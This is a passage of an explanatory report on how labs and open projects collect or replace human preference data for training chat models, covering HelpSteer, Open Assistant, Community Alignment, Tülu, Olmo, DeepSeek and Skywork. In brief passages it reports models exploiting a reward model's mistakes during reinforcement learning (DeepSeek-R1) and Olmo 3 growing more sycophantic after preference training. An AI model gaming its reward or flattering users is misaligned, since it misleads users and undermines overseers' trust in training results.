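This meaning of "on-policy" differs from the one that matters to a team buying comparisons. The experiment varied the reward model's starting point and its prompts, but didn't separately test whether it matters whose answers the judges compared. It therefore only indirectly supports Lambert's claim that comparisons of a model's own answers are particularly important.

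More direct tests have mostly used AI labels, as an earlier experiment for Tülu 3 did. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train three models on either the models' own answers or a public collection of other models' answers. A separate preference model labeled both sets. The figures below are length-adjusted win rates against reference answers, with changes in percentage points.

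| Model | Win rate before | Change with others' answers | Change with its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6% | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr 7B | 8.1% | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Zephyr 7B, already trained on others' answers | 20.8% | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | +0.2 | −1.6 |

Llama 3, which Meta had already trained on preferences, gained three times as much from its own answers as from other models' answers. Zephyr gained more from other models' answers at first, then much more from its own. Phi-2, the smallest model, got slightly worse when trained on its own answers.

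Sun and colleagues conclude that training has two stages. A weak model first needs varied answers to learn broadly what people prefer, and comparisons of its own answers become more useful once it can write fairly good ones. This fits Meta's early use of public comparisons for Llama 2. It also suggests that a new team could save money by not having people compare a weak model's answers. However, the results come from small models and a single artificial judge, so the right time to switch could be quite different with human labels.

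A team may not need to replace all its data either. When Pan and colleagues mixed in 10% on-policy data, using the model's own answers as the losing ones, the model's win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. Using 20% gave no further gain. With poorer winning answers, the same change raised the win rate only from 25.8% to 27.7%. Fresh answers helped most when the rest of the data was already good, but in that case the score on a truthfulness test fell by about two points.

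The strongest recent result in favor of continual updates comes from Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), which updated both the reward model and the chat model as new choices came in. With fewer than 20,000 labels, its method matched ordinary RLHF on a fixed set of 200,000. At $5 a label, that would cut the labeling cost from $1 million to less than $100,000.

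Only part of this gain comes from using the current model's answers. The method also estimates how uncertain the reward model is, looks for the most informative comparisons, and adds a small positive amount to each reward. Asghari and colleagues expect a million labels used this way to match a billion used in the ordinary way, but this is an extrapolation, since a million is about 50 times as many labels as they needed to match the fixed set.

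According to *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), most existing implementations still collect their comparisons once, from models that don't change. Cost and convenience are probably part of the reason. To use DeepMind's method with paid annotators, a developer would have to feed the annotators' choices into the training system continually, so a vendor that delivers a file once a week would be too slow.

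## Open projects that published their collection methods

Few projects have released human comparisons with a detailed account of how they collected them. The fullest accounts come from Open Assistant in 2023, NVIDIA's HelpSteer series, and Meta's Community Alignment, which first appeared in July 2025. NVIDIA and Meta had far more money than most newcomers, but their reports describe several parts of the process that the InstructGPT and Llama 2 papers left out, including some that went wrong.

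### Open Assistant's volunteers

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) describes how Open Assistant collected its data without a vendor. More than 13,500 volunteers wrote prompts, answered them in the chatbot's place, labeled each other's messages and ranked the answers. They earned points, many of which depended on how other volunteers later judged their work. Moderators also had a "Trollboard", which ranked people by the complaints and down-votes they received.

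Volunteers could choose their tasks, and so many chose to write prompts that the organizers held a lottery to decide which prompts to continue. Of the 66,497 conversations in the full dataset, 52,159 were single prompts waiting in the lottery, and only 10,968 were complete. A small number of people did much of the work. In a survey with 270 responses, 89% of respondents were men, and the median age was 26.

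Open Assistant's most instructive problem was that its volunteers ranked answers written by other volunteers, whereas OpenAI's contractors had ranked answers written by a model. The reward model was therefore trained on rankings of human-written answers but used to score a chat model's answers. Reinforcement learning gave mixed results. For one model with 30 billion parameters, it raised a chatbot rating from 979 to 1,068 but lowered the score on a programming test from 0.20 to 0.15. Köpf and colleagues suspected that the human-written answers were partly responsible.

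Open Assistant already needed rankings of volunteers' answers for quality control, so it reused them as preference data instead of collecting rankings the way OpenAI had. Secrecy didn't cause this difference, since OpenAI had published its method a year earlier. But OpenAI's paper gave no indication of how much a team would lose by changing this step.

### NVIDIA's HelpSteer series

NVIDIA's first HelpSteer dataset, from 2023, had only one annotator for each answer. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor that was checked much more heavily. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added direct choices between the same answers, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to specialists and other languages. The table gives agreement as weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

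| | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2-Preference | HelpSteer3-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Rating of each answer, 0 to 4, on five qualities | Choice between two answers, with its strength | Choice between two answers, with its strength |
| Vendor | Scale AI | Scale AI | Scale AI; Translated for languages other than English |
| Annotators | About 1,000, all in the US and fluent in English | Same project | Over 6,400 in 77 countries and regions; relevant degree for science, work experience for code, fluency for languages |
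| Prompts | Over 95% from ShareGPT, where people shared ChatGPT conversations | Same | WildChat for general and science; ShareGPT for code and languages |
| Annotators per item | 3 to 5 | 3 to 5 | 3 to 5 |
| Items dropped | Closest three ratings more than 2 points apart | Closest three choices more than 2 points apart, or averaging to a tie | Closest three choices more than 2 points apart, or anyone called both answers invalid |
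| Agreement before filtering | 0.465 (helpfulness) | 0.489 | Not reported |
| Agreement after filtering | 0.791 (helpfulness) | 0.878 | 0.890 |
| Final size | 10,681 pairs | 7,118 pairs | 40,476 pairs, including ties not used in training |

NVIDIA took some care to ensure that other companies can legally use its datasets commercially. Many AI companies forbid customers to use a model's output to build a competitor, so NVIDIA kept only the users' side of the ShareGPT conversations and had its own model write new replies. For HelpSteer3-Preference, it also got Mistral's permission to release answers from two Mistral models.

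For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA sorted the prompts into about 1,000 topics and sampled evenly from them, giving extra weight to the most complex prompts.

### Why half the annotations went

HelpSteer2's early ratings were poor, with agreement on coherence at only 0.169, not far above chance. NVIDIA and Scale AI worked through the cases that confused annotators, and Wang and colleagues give two examples. Annotators didn't know whether an answer's coherence depended on earlier turns, or how to rate helpfulness when the prompt was unclear. InstructGPT's published guidelines don't include a history of problems like these.

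Scale AI also had at least two people review each annotation, and removed the work of annotators it didn't trust or who consistently disagreed with others. If the first three helpfulness ratings of an answer were too far apart, two more people rated it. The average was 3.41 annotators per answer, so about one answer in five must have needed the extra pair. NVIDIA and Scale AI threw out about half of all annotations. The finished dataset has roughly 64,000 sets of ratings, which implies that they collected about 128,000. A project with a similar rejection rate would need to budget for about twice as many annotations as it plans to keep.

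HelpSteer2 is a small dataset that trained a good reward model. NVIDIA used Llama 3 70B to compare several datasets on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%, Open Assistant's data 79.1%, Anthropic's public comparisons 73.9% and the first HelpSteer 66.1%. Despite its problems, Open Assistant's volunteer data did better than the data from Anthropic's paid crowdworkers.

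On ordinary chat, Anthropic's data did slightly better than HelpSteer2 (94.4% against 91.3%). HelpSteer2's overall advantage came mostly from harder pairs and reasoning. HelpSteer2 also had newer answers and ratings of five separate qualities, so the test can't isolate the effect of the filtering.

### Forced choices

HelpSteer2-Preference did not let annotators call a tie. They had to say that one answer was slightly better, better or much better, unless both were too bad to compare. NVIDIA wanted annotators to look for small differences instead of choosing a neutral option. This partly worked. Annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, so their choices contained information that the ratings had missed.

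Forcing a choice can also produce the "non-attitudes" that Ghafouri and colleagues found in ratings. In HelpSteer2-Preference, 22% of the pairs still averaged out to a tie, and NVIDIA excluded them. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, a 2026 paper, publishes its full annotation guidelines. Its 16 annotators also had to choose one of two research reports, but they could mark their confidence as low, which flagged the pair for another look.

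NVIDIA also tested ways to use the strength of a preference. Meta's margin made no difference to the overall RewardBench score, which was 91.5% with or without it. Multiplying the loss by the strength, so that "much better" counts three times as much as "slightly better", raised the score to 92.7%. The gain is small and on only one benchmark, but labs rarely publish practical comparisons like this.

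### What the filtered agreement is worth

Even useless data would show high agreement after filtering, so the high figures are not evidence that the data is good. Suppose five people choose at random among the six strengths of preference. At least three of them must favor the same answer, and any two choices favoring the same answer are at most two points apart, so NVIDIA's rule could never drop the pair of answers for disagreement. Keeping only the closest three choices from each group of five would then give a weighted kappa above 0.8.

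The agreement of 0.489 before filtering is much better evidence that annotators were paying attention, since random clicking would give about zero. NVIDIA also dropped just 10% of pairs, whereas the rule would drop about 72% if each pair had only three annotators, all clicking at random. For HelpSteer3-Preference, however, NVIDIA reported agreement only after filtering. Anyone who copies the method should record agreement before removing anything.

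Wang and colleagues filtered out pairs on which annotators disagreed widely, partly because the task might have been too subjective. This is sensible if the annotators' job is to find the better answer, but it also discards real differences in what people want.

### Specialists, guidelines and a second vendor

HelpSteer3-Preference comes with full guidelines, under which annotators should prioritize overall helpfulness, then correctness, then clarity. They should consider length and complexity only if everything else is equal, and slightly prefer the shorter answer if they still see a tie.

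In one example of how to weigh mistakes, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One answer correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while the other gets those right but names England. The first answer should rank higher despite having more errors, because the user asked about the winner.

The guidelines leave out much of what makes chat models hard to train. Annotators had to skip anything unsafe and any request for medical, legal or financial advice, which would have included the question about measuring a child's medicine. A team that copies these guidelines still has to write its own rules for such cases.

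The two vendors' annotators also differed in how strong their preferences were, which a buyer might never notice. On general, science and code prompts, Scale AI's annotators most often chose "better", while the choices of Translated's annotators clustered around a tie. NVIDIA suggests that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. Neither explanation fits all the evidence, because Scale AI's annotators had also produced HelpSteer2-Preference, which clustered around a tie, and the code prompts came from the same source as the multilingual ones. Perhaps Scale AI changed its training between projects. Such differences might be one reason that data from different vendors could produce very different models, as Meta had reported.

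### Where the scores stand

In October 2024, a reward model trained on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer2-Preference scored 94.1% on RewardBench, the best of more than 140 models. By May 2025, the top models exceeded 95% and NVIDIA had stopped using the benchmark. RewardBench also had flaws that let a model pick the right answer for the wrong reason. In its mathematics questions, for example, correct and incorrect answers formatted the final result differently.

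NVIDIA moved to two harder tests. RM-Bench pairs good answers with copies that contain planted errors, and in its hard pairs the wrong answer is longer or more elaborately formatted. JudgeBench tests whether a model can identify the correct answer in subjects such as reasoning and coding. The table shows the results as of May 2025.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard pairs | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
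| The October 2024 leader | 70.7% | 48.0% | 66.9% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, newer base model | 77.3% | 64.5% | 68.6% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, English parts | 79.9% | 71.1% | 73.7% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, multilingual part | 82.4% | 80.0% | 69.4% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, everything | 78.5% | 71.9% | 68.9% |

The former leader scored slightly below chance when the wrong answer looked more impressive. Retraining it on HelpSteer2-Preference raised its overall score by 6.6 points, more than half of the improvement to 82.4%. The retraining also used a newer base model and a somewhat different recipe, so the new data accounts for only part of the gain.

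Telling annotators to prefer the shorter of two tied answers didn't remove the bias towards length. The English reward model chose the right answer 84.6% of the time when both answers were concise, but only 59.8% when the wrong one was long. The multilingual model's accuracy dropped by only about six points.

The published guidelines also help explain why a reward model trained only on the code comparisons scored just 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding questions. Those questions test only correctness, but NVIDIA had asked annotators to consider comments and coding style too. Without the guidelines, an outsider might have blamed the low score on careless labeling.

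The reward model with the highest benchmark score also didn't produce the best chat model. NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.3 70B with three of these reward models, then tested it on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user prompts. Its score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the English reward model, 80.7 with the October 2024 leader and 69.8 with the multilingual one. Each run used its own prompts, which may explain the multilingual reward model's poor result.

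These scores are now a year and a half old, so they are more useful for comparing datasets than for ranking models today. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) includes Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which NVIDIA trained on HelpSteer2, among the public models in its comparison.

### Community Alignment

Meta built Community Alignment to record how people differ, whereas NVIDIA tried to find the answer that most annotators would accept. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, after a second wave of collection in autumn 2025. The median annotator made 67 comparisons. In each one, the annotator chose one answer out of four, which gives three pairs in which the chosen answer beat another.

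Annotators had to follow their own opinion and ignore what they thought "the company or others might value". They earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. At least ten people judged the same answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study their disagreements.

Meta was mainly concerned that annotators can only choose from the answers they see. It asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between answers written to reflect different values, and compared their choices with the answers of 21 language models. In English, the models' answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. The answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and rarely reflected religious tradition or an emphasis on economic and physical security. Sampling the same model four times, even with high randomness, usually produced four answers with the same outlook.

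To get more varied answers, Meta asked one model for several at once and instructed it to make them "represent diverse values". Researchers call this negatively correlated sampling, because having one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether this helped training. They used DPO to steer a small Llama model towards traditional values. When trained on independently sampled answers, the model beat the original 49% of the time, no better than chance. Using answers from 21 different models raised this to 56%, and using the deliberately varied answers raised it to 81%. A language model both labeled the training pairs and judged the results, so the experiment shows that the method can steer a model towards what that judge rates as traditional values, but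 it is weaker evidence of what people would think of the trained model.

Answers written to represent different values may be unlike what the model normally writes, so the comparisons are less on-policy. The comparisons probably also reveal more about annotators' values than about which of two similar answers is more accurate. Meta included one ordinary answer in the first turn of each conversation, which helps a little.

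Personal opinions have no right answer, so Meta's hidden tests could check only whether annotators were paying attention. In one test, the user asked for a school science essay, and three of the four answers were about a cruise, a recipe and a joke. Meta removed annotators who failed twice. But each person did ten training tasks and only 9.4% of tasks were tests, so most people would have seen about one. The written explanations may have been a better check. Auditors read a sample of them, and a group of 500 annotators could start the main work only when at least 85% of those explanations were of medium or high quality. Meta removed more than 350 people in all.

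Meta was also unusually open about its recruiting failures. Many people over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. In India, 69% of annotators were men. Everyone had to know some English because the instructions were in English and the auditors needed to read the explanations. This requirement made it harder to find people with less education. Meta eventually built subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but gave up on balancing education.

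### What a newcomer can copy

These reports cover most of the work of a single collection, though with gaps at nearly every step.

| Part of the work | What is available | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | NVIDIA's entry requirements; Meta's training phase | How many applicants failed, and whether stricter entry improved the data |
| Prompts | Ways to sample public logs by topic and difficulty | Which prompts improved the model most |
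| Guidelines | Full instructions from all three projects | Most of the misunderstandings behind each revision |
| Checking labels | Rules for outliers, attention tests and audits | How much each check contributed |
| Cost | Meta's hourly rates | Time per task and the total bill |
| Rounds | Almost nothing | Schedules, failed updates and what changed between rounds |

None of the projects describes collecting preferences in repeated rounds as one model improved. HelpSteer2 came closest, with 86% of its answers drawn from three generations of NVIDIA's own models. HelpSteer3-Preference used 17 models from several developers, and Community Alignment used a single fixed version of Llama. Not using rounds is reasonable for a public dataset, which has to be useful to people training many different models. But a newcomer who wants to run rounds has to rely mainly on Anthropic's and Meta's papers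 from 2022 and 2023.

Rejected work is also poorly documented. Open Assistant released the messages it had filtered out as spam, but spam is the easiest kind of bad data to recognize. NVIDIA's figure of one half for rejected work combines careless work, honest disagreement and confusion about the instructions. A new team would learn more from a single rejected batch with the reason for each rejection than from that total.

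Feedback to annotators is the other large gap. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge whether an answer follows instructions, says that its developers regularly checked annotators' work and gave them feedback, but doesn't quote any of it. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) describes a method that others could copy. Annotators judged which of two answers handled private information better, and only then saw an AI-written list of what each answer had revealed. They could change their judgement if they had missed something. This works because an AI model can list the personal details in an answer. The method would be harder to use for short stories, where the annotator and the AI might have different tastes.

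## Open models trained without new human comparisons

Many developers of open models collect no new human comparisons. Instead, they use AI feedback or build pairs of answers in which one should be better. If their chat models are about as good as those from companies with large annotation programs, unpublished know-how was less of a barrier than Schulman's term "moat" suggests.

### What a fair test needs

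Two chat models can differ for many reasons besides preference data. In an ideal test, two teams would start from the same base model with the same computing budget, and only one would have human comparisons. Nobody has run this test at scale, so the best available evidence comes from comparing finished models of similar size. Outsiders also rarely know how many human comparisons went into a company's model.

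Chat quality is also hard to measure. Most standard tests cover knowledge, mathematics or code. AlpacaEval, a common automatic test of chat, has a language model choose between two answers to the same request. Because these judges tend to choose longer answers, developers usually report a length-controlled score, which estimates the result if both answers were equally long. The score doesn't correct for other features of style. The judge is also usually an OpenAI model, so a chat model trained on GPT-4o's choices may score well regardless of what people think of its answers.

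### Tülu 3's AI judge

*Tulu 3* (2024) describes how the Allen Institute for AI trained chat models from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. For each prompt, the institute picked four models at random from a pool of open and closed ones and had each write an answer. GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The institute used the answer with the highest average as the preferred one and drew the rejected one at random from those that scored lower. It trained the 8-billion-parameter model on 271,409 of these pairs. At $5 per comparison, the same number of human comparisons would have cost about $1.4 million.

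The institute also tested whether on-policy data helps when a model does the judging. It built three datasets from the same prompts: one with only other models' answers, one that always paired an answer from Tülu 3's own supervised model with another model's answer, and one that mixed the two kinds of pair. Including Tülu 3's own answers raised the average test score. This took none of the scheduling that a vendor contract requires, because an AI judge is available whenever the new model is ready. The final mixture contained only 19,444 on-policy pairs, about 7% of the total for the 8-billion-parameter model.

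Adding new prompts also helped, but making more pairs from the same prompts didn't. The institute made extra pairs from the four answers to each prompt in UltraFeedback, a public collection of AI-judged answers. This increased the number of pairs from 64,000 to 383,000, but the results stayed about the same.

Some pairs can be made without anyone judging the quality of the responses. Lambert gives the example of asking a model to write a poem about a goldfish with every sentence starting with "g", then asking again without that condition. The first poem is the better answer to the full request. The institute made nearly 20,000 pairs this way, and they clearly improved the model's ability to follow precise instructions. Similar synthetic pairs for mathematics and code slightly lowered the average score.

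The finished models did better on average than Meta's chat versions of Llama 3.1. The comparison is nearly fair, since both started from the same base models and Meta had years of experience with annotators. However, of the twelve measures the institute used while developing its preference data, only AlpacaEval covers open-ended chat. The institute also chose its mixture of pairs to maximize the average on its development tests, so the comparison is better evidence of general ability than of which model people would rather talk to.

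### Olmo 3 and pairs without a judge

The institute then applied the Tülu 3 recipe to its own base models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the resulting chat models were competitive with similarly sized open-weight models, which anyone can download but whose training data may be private.

For *Olmo 3* (2025), the institute updated the recipe by replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-4.1 as judge and using better models to write the answers, but the average score didn't improve. The developers suspected that nearly all the answers were now good, so the preferred answer was hardly better than the rejected one. They added weaker models to the pool and always used the worst answer as the rejected one.

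The developers also tried delta learning, which uses no judge. A large model, Qwen3 32B, writes the preferred answer and a very small one, Qwen3 0.6B, writes the other. They assume the large model's answer is better. The table shows how each method affected a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Preference data | Average of nine tests | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 23.8 |
| OLMo 2's pairs | 55.5 | 35.2 |
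| Newer judge and answers | 55.4 | 47.5 |
| The same, with weaker models added | 56.3 | 44.4 |
| The same, with the worst answer always losing | 57.4 | 47.0 |
| Large model over small model, no judge | 57.6 | 46.1 |
| Both kinds of pair | 60.4 | 49.8 |

Delta learning, which makes pairs without a judge, did as well as the best judged pairs, a surprising result given how much work goes into getting judgements right. Combining the two did better still, although just over two-thirds of the lead over delta learning alone came from a single reasoning test. The update that the developers considered a failure raised the AlpacaEval score by more than 12 points. A team that cared mainly about chat would have considered it a success, though the gain may only show that GPT-4.1 and the test's judge favour similar answers.

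The larger model can be compared with company models of about the same size. IFBench, in the last column, tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Model | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B, supervised only | 42.2 | 29.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, after preference training | 69.7 | 36.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, final | 59.8 | 39.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65.5 | 31.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B, without reasoning | 67.9 | 31.3 |
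| Qwen 2.5 32B | 81.9 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | 84.3 | 37.2 |

After preference training, Olmo was slightly ahead of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 on chat. It then lost ten points on chat during reinforcement learning, which mostly rewarded correct answers and following instructions. It finished behind all four company models on chat but ahead of them on IFBench. Qwen 2.5's chat score is hard to explain, because the 7-billion-parameter version scored only 23.0. Still, the best company model has a large lead over Olmo on chat. The base models and computing budgets differed, so that lead could have little to do with human comparisons.

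The institute avoided annotators but still needed its own judgement. This was also tacit know-how, though the institute published much of it. In both kinds of pair, the preferred answer tended to be longer, and in a fifth of the pairs it was more than 500 tokens longer. For chat prompts, the developers kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. This lowered some test scores, but in "vibe tests", where they read the answers themselves, they almost always preferred the more concise model. They also found that more preference data eventually made the model worse, and that adding coding prompts could lower coding scores. They limited WildChat to 35% of the prompts, explaining that anyone who read its prompts for a month would do the same.

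The substitutes can also introduce faults that the usual tests miss. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 agreed with users' mistaken views more than twice as often after preference training, and that later reinforcement learning didn't fix this. A model trained only on the pairs made without a judge was more sycophantic than one trained only on GPT-judged pairs. Perhaps the large Qwen model agreed with users more readily than the small one did, and nobody checked. Human comparisons might not have prevented the problem, because paid annotators and users can also reward sycophancy.

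### DeepSeek and the newer open-weight models

The Chinese developer DeepSeek used its own model as the judge. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that the model scored 87.0% on RewardBench, about the same as the best versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Taking the majority of six judgements raised the score to 89.6%. DeepSeek therefore had the model judge its own answers to open-ended questions by majority vote.

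*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives more detail about the preference data for DeepSeek's reasoning model. DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 score each pair of answers four times, in random order because judges can favor whichever answer comes first. It averaged the four scores and kept only pairs with a clear difference. It also made sure the preferred answers weren't longer than the others overall. This left 66,000 pairs for the helpfulness reward model. The prompts came from public datasets and from users who had agreed to share their data. DeepSeek trained a separate safety model on 106,000 prompts, with answers marked as safe or unsafe under written guidelines.

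DeepSeek made little use of these reward models. It trained R1 on mathematics, coding and logic using automatic checks of the answers. In the last stage of reinforcement learning, it used preference scores only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model began to exploit the reward model's mistakes when trained on them for longer. Anthropic and Meta had dealt with the same problem by collecting new comparisons from people. Using the scores for fewer steps is much cheaper, but it also limits how much the model can learn from preferences.

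R1 shows that a well-funded company can do without human judgements for its helpfulness comparisons, but DeepSeek did not do without people altogether. Human annotators checked the accuracy of some of R1's training examples, and the company had users of its own.

Later reports describe similar methods. NVIDIA, which had bought human comparisons for its HelpSteer series, trained the reward model for *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) on 82,000 pairs from public and in-house sources. In some pairs, the good answer came from a weaker model and the bad one from a stronger model, the reverse of Olmo's pairs. This makes the comparison harder, since the reward model can't just score the stronger model's writing higher. To get the bad answers, NVIDIA had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the prompt so that the stronger model answered a different question. Asking strong models to include subtle mistakes didn't work.

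*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese open-model project, describes an even simpler method. Each supervised model writes several answers to a prompt, and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scores them. The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. For safety prompts, the best answer must score above 3 out of 5, so the model doesn't learn to imitate the less bad of two unsafe answers. All the answers come from the models being trained, so a small team gets on-policy data without annotators.

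### Where people still add value

Skywork, a Chinese AI company, used a small number of human judgments to guide a very large number of AI judgments. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2*, fewer than 20 annotators checked 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. That comes to about 100,000 judgments for less than $100,000, although some of the researchers also labeled pairs without pay.

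The process had four steps, which the team repeated eight times:

1. Annotators check a set of public comparisons. They can use search engines, run code and consult language models, but must make the final decision themselves.
2. The team trains a reward model on comparisons labeled by language models and tests it on those that people have checked.
3. It looks for unchecked pairs similar to the ones the reward model got wrong or was unsure about. A wrong prediction leads to eight new pairs, while a correct prediction made with 90% confidence leads to only one.
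4. Several language models label the new pairs and vote. They first see similar pairs that people have already judged.

This produced about a million pairs. The team then used its reward models and language models to filter tens of millions more without further human work, and kept 26 million in all. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on these pairs averaged 85.8% across seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model in the comparison, almost nine times as large, averaged 73.8%.

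The team also measured how much human checking helped in the first cycle. Filtering a sample of public comparisons with language models alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human checking raised it by 2.3. In a separate experiment, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs had almost no effect. Most public preference data already contains AI-written answers or AI labels, so another round of AI labeling may have added little new information.

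The annotation procedure mattered more than human involvement alone. Annotators who saw only the conversation and two answers improved the score by 0.4 points. Giving them a description of what a good answer to each prompt needed raised the gain to 1.1, and the full procedure, with its tools and rules, raised it to 3.2. This is some of the best public evidence that know-how makes human labels more valuable. But it also suggests that a team can develop much of this know-how without inside knowledge, since Skywork's team did so with fewer than 20 annotators.

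The next table shows how often each method agreed with labels that people carefully checked. Objective pairs mostly involve something that can be verified, such as a fact or a piece of code.

| Who labeled the pair | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, plus similar human-checked examples | 93% | 84% |

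People beat language models by 6 points on objective pairs and by 13 on subjective ones, where there was no fact to look up. The test favors the combined methods, because people using AI tools produced the labels that counted as correct. On subjective pairs, "correct" also means little more than agreement with Skywork's own annotators and guidelines.

The objective column is probably out of date. Skywork couldn't afford to use the strongest reasoning models of 2025 at this scale, and models have improved a lot since. Its researchers already considered language models more reliable than ordinary annotators for mathematics and code. The gap on subjective pairs may last longer, since better reasoning doesn't reveal which tone a particular group of people would like.

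*Tulu 3* includes a less direct comparison. The institute took prompts from HelpSteer2, whose answers NVIDIA's annotators had judged, and from two other public datasets. It had models write new answers and GPT-4o rate them. Chat models trained on the new versions did better than those trained on the originals. This shows a developer can improve on a bought dataset without annotators, but the improvement may have come more from the new answers than from the new labels. A fair comparison of the labels would have kept NVIDIA's answers and had GPT-4o rate them.

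### Borrowed judgement

OpenAI trained its chat models partly on human comparisons, so a developer that asks GPT-4o to choose between two answers gets some of the benefit of OpenAI's annotators without learning how OpenAI hired, instructed or checked them. On this view, open developers used the results of OpenAI's know-how, so they didn't show that it was unnecessary.

The objection applies to some projects more than others.

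| Project | What decided the better answer | Who made the deciding models |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | GPT-4o's ratings | OpenAI (closed) |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | GPT-4.1 for about half the pairs; model size for most of the rest | OpenAI (closed); mostly Alibaba (open-weight) |
| Olmo 3 Think, a reasoning model | Model size | Alibaba (open-weight) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3's judgements | DeepSeek itself |
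| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Annotators and a group of language models | Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |
| LLM-jp-4 | gpt-oss-120b's scores | OpenAI (open-weight) |

Closed judges seem to have been convenient rather than necessary. In the Tülu 3 project, the institute had five models judge the same 10,000 prompts and answers, then trained a chat model on each set of judgements. The average score was 57.3 with GPT-4o as judge and 57.2 with Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. Changing the random seed in an earlier stage of training moved the average by up to 0.3 points, so the two judges were effectively tied. Even the much smaller Llama 3.1 70B reached 56.6. The institute chose GPT-4o because it was easy to use, cheap and fast.

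Developers who use an open-weight judge still borrow human judgement, because Meta trained its Llama chat models on human comparisons. The same is true of gpt-oss-120b if its training resembled that of OpenAI's other models. Olmo 3 Think comes closer to avoiding borrowed judgement, since its 200,000 preference pairs treat a larger Qwen model's answers as better than a smaller one's without anyone judging them. But the preferred answers still reflect whatever preferences Alibaba trained into the larger model. Some of Olmo's demonstrations also came from GPT-4.1, so OpenAI's influence could have entered at an earlier stage.

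DeepSeek's case is harder to classify. It used its own model, V3, to judge R1's answers, but that doesn't establish how V3 learned to judge. None of these projects settled whether a good chat model can be built without relying on human preferences, even indirectly. That would require training a judge with no human preferences and no output from models that had learned them, then using it to build a good chat model.

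Some evidence suggests that using another model's judgements doesn't limit a developer to that model's ability. On a benchmark of people's votes from Chatbot Arena, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model predicted 77.3% of the choices, compared with 67.7% for GPT-4o and 67.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had both helped to label its training data. Skywork's annotators may explain the difference, or the public data may have contained similar votes. Olmo's developers also found that training their model to imitate Qwen3 32B's reasoning made it worse, but training it to prefer the same kind of answer over a much weaker one made it better.

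The objection therefore doesn't show that rivals needed the know-how themselves, since a developer that wants to catch up can pay to use a judge model or download one. The objection does suggest that someone first had to know how to collect human preferences, and that a lab with the strongest model would gain less from using another developer's judge.

### What the labs still buy

Leading labs still pay a great deal for human data, which suggests that AI judges can't entirely replace people. Mercor, a single vendor, pays its contractors more than $4 million a day, according to the Star. Lambert estimates that Llama 2's comparisons cost $6–10 million in total, about what Mercor pays out in two days. But the Mercor figure covers all its clients and every kind of work, and most of the jobs that journalists describe aren't comparisons.

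Josh Dzieza's feature, republished by 凤凰网, follows a worker under the pseudonym Katya through three Mercor projects. In the first and third, she wrote rubrics with matching requests and ideal answers. In the second, she assessed whether a chatbot followed instructions and used a suitable tone in conversations with real users, many of whom seemed to be practicing English in Malaysia and Vietnam. Only the second project resembles the work of InstructGPT's contractors, but she seems to have assessed conversations against criteria instead of choosing between two answers.

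Other workers write out each step of their reasoning for a model to learn from, or grade answers using criteria that someone else wrote. Some build simulated workplaces. Teams of lawyers, consultants or bankers get email accounts and calendars and produce a hundred or more documents about an invented business problem, such as whether a mining company should move into data centers. A second team then uses the documents to write tasks that the model fails, along with criteria for grading its attempts. One team's name included the number 133, so there may be many of these simulations.

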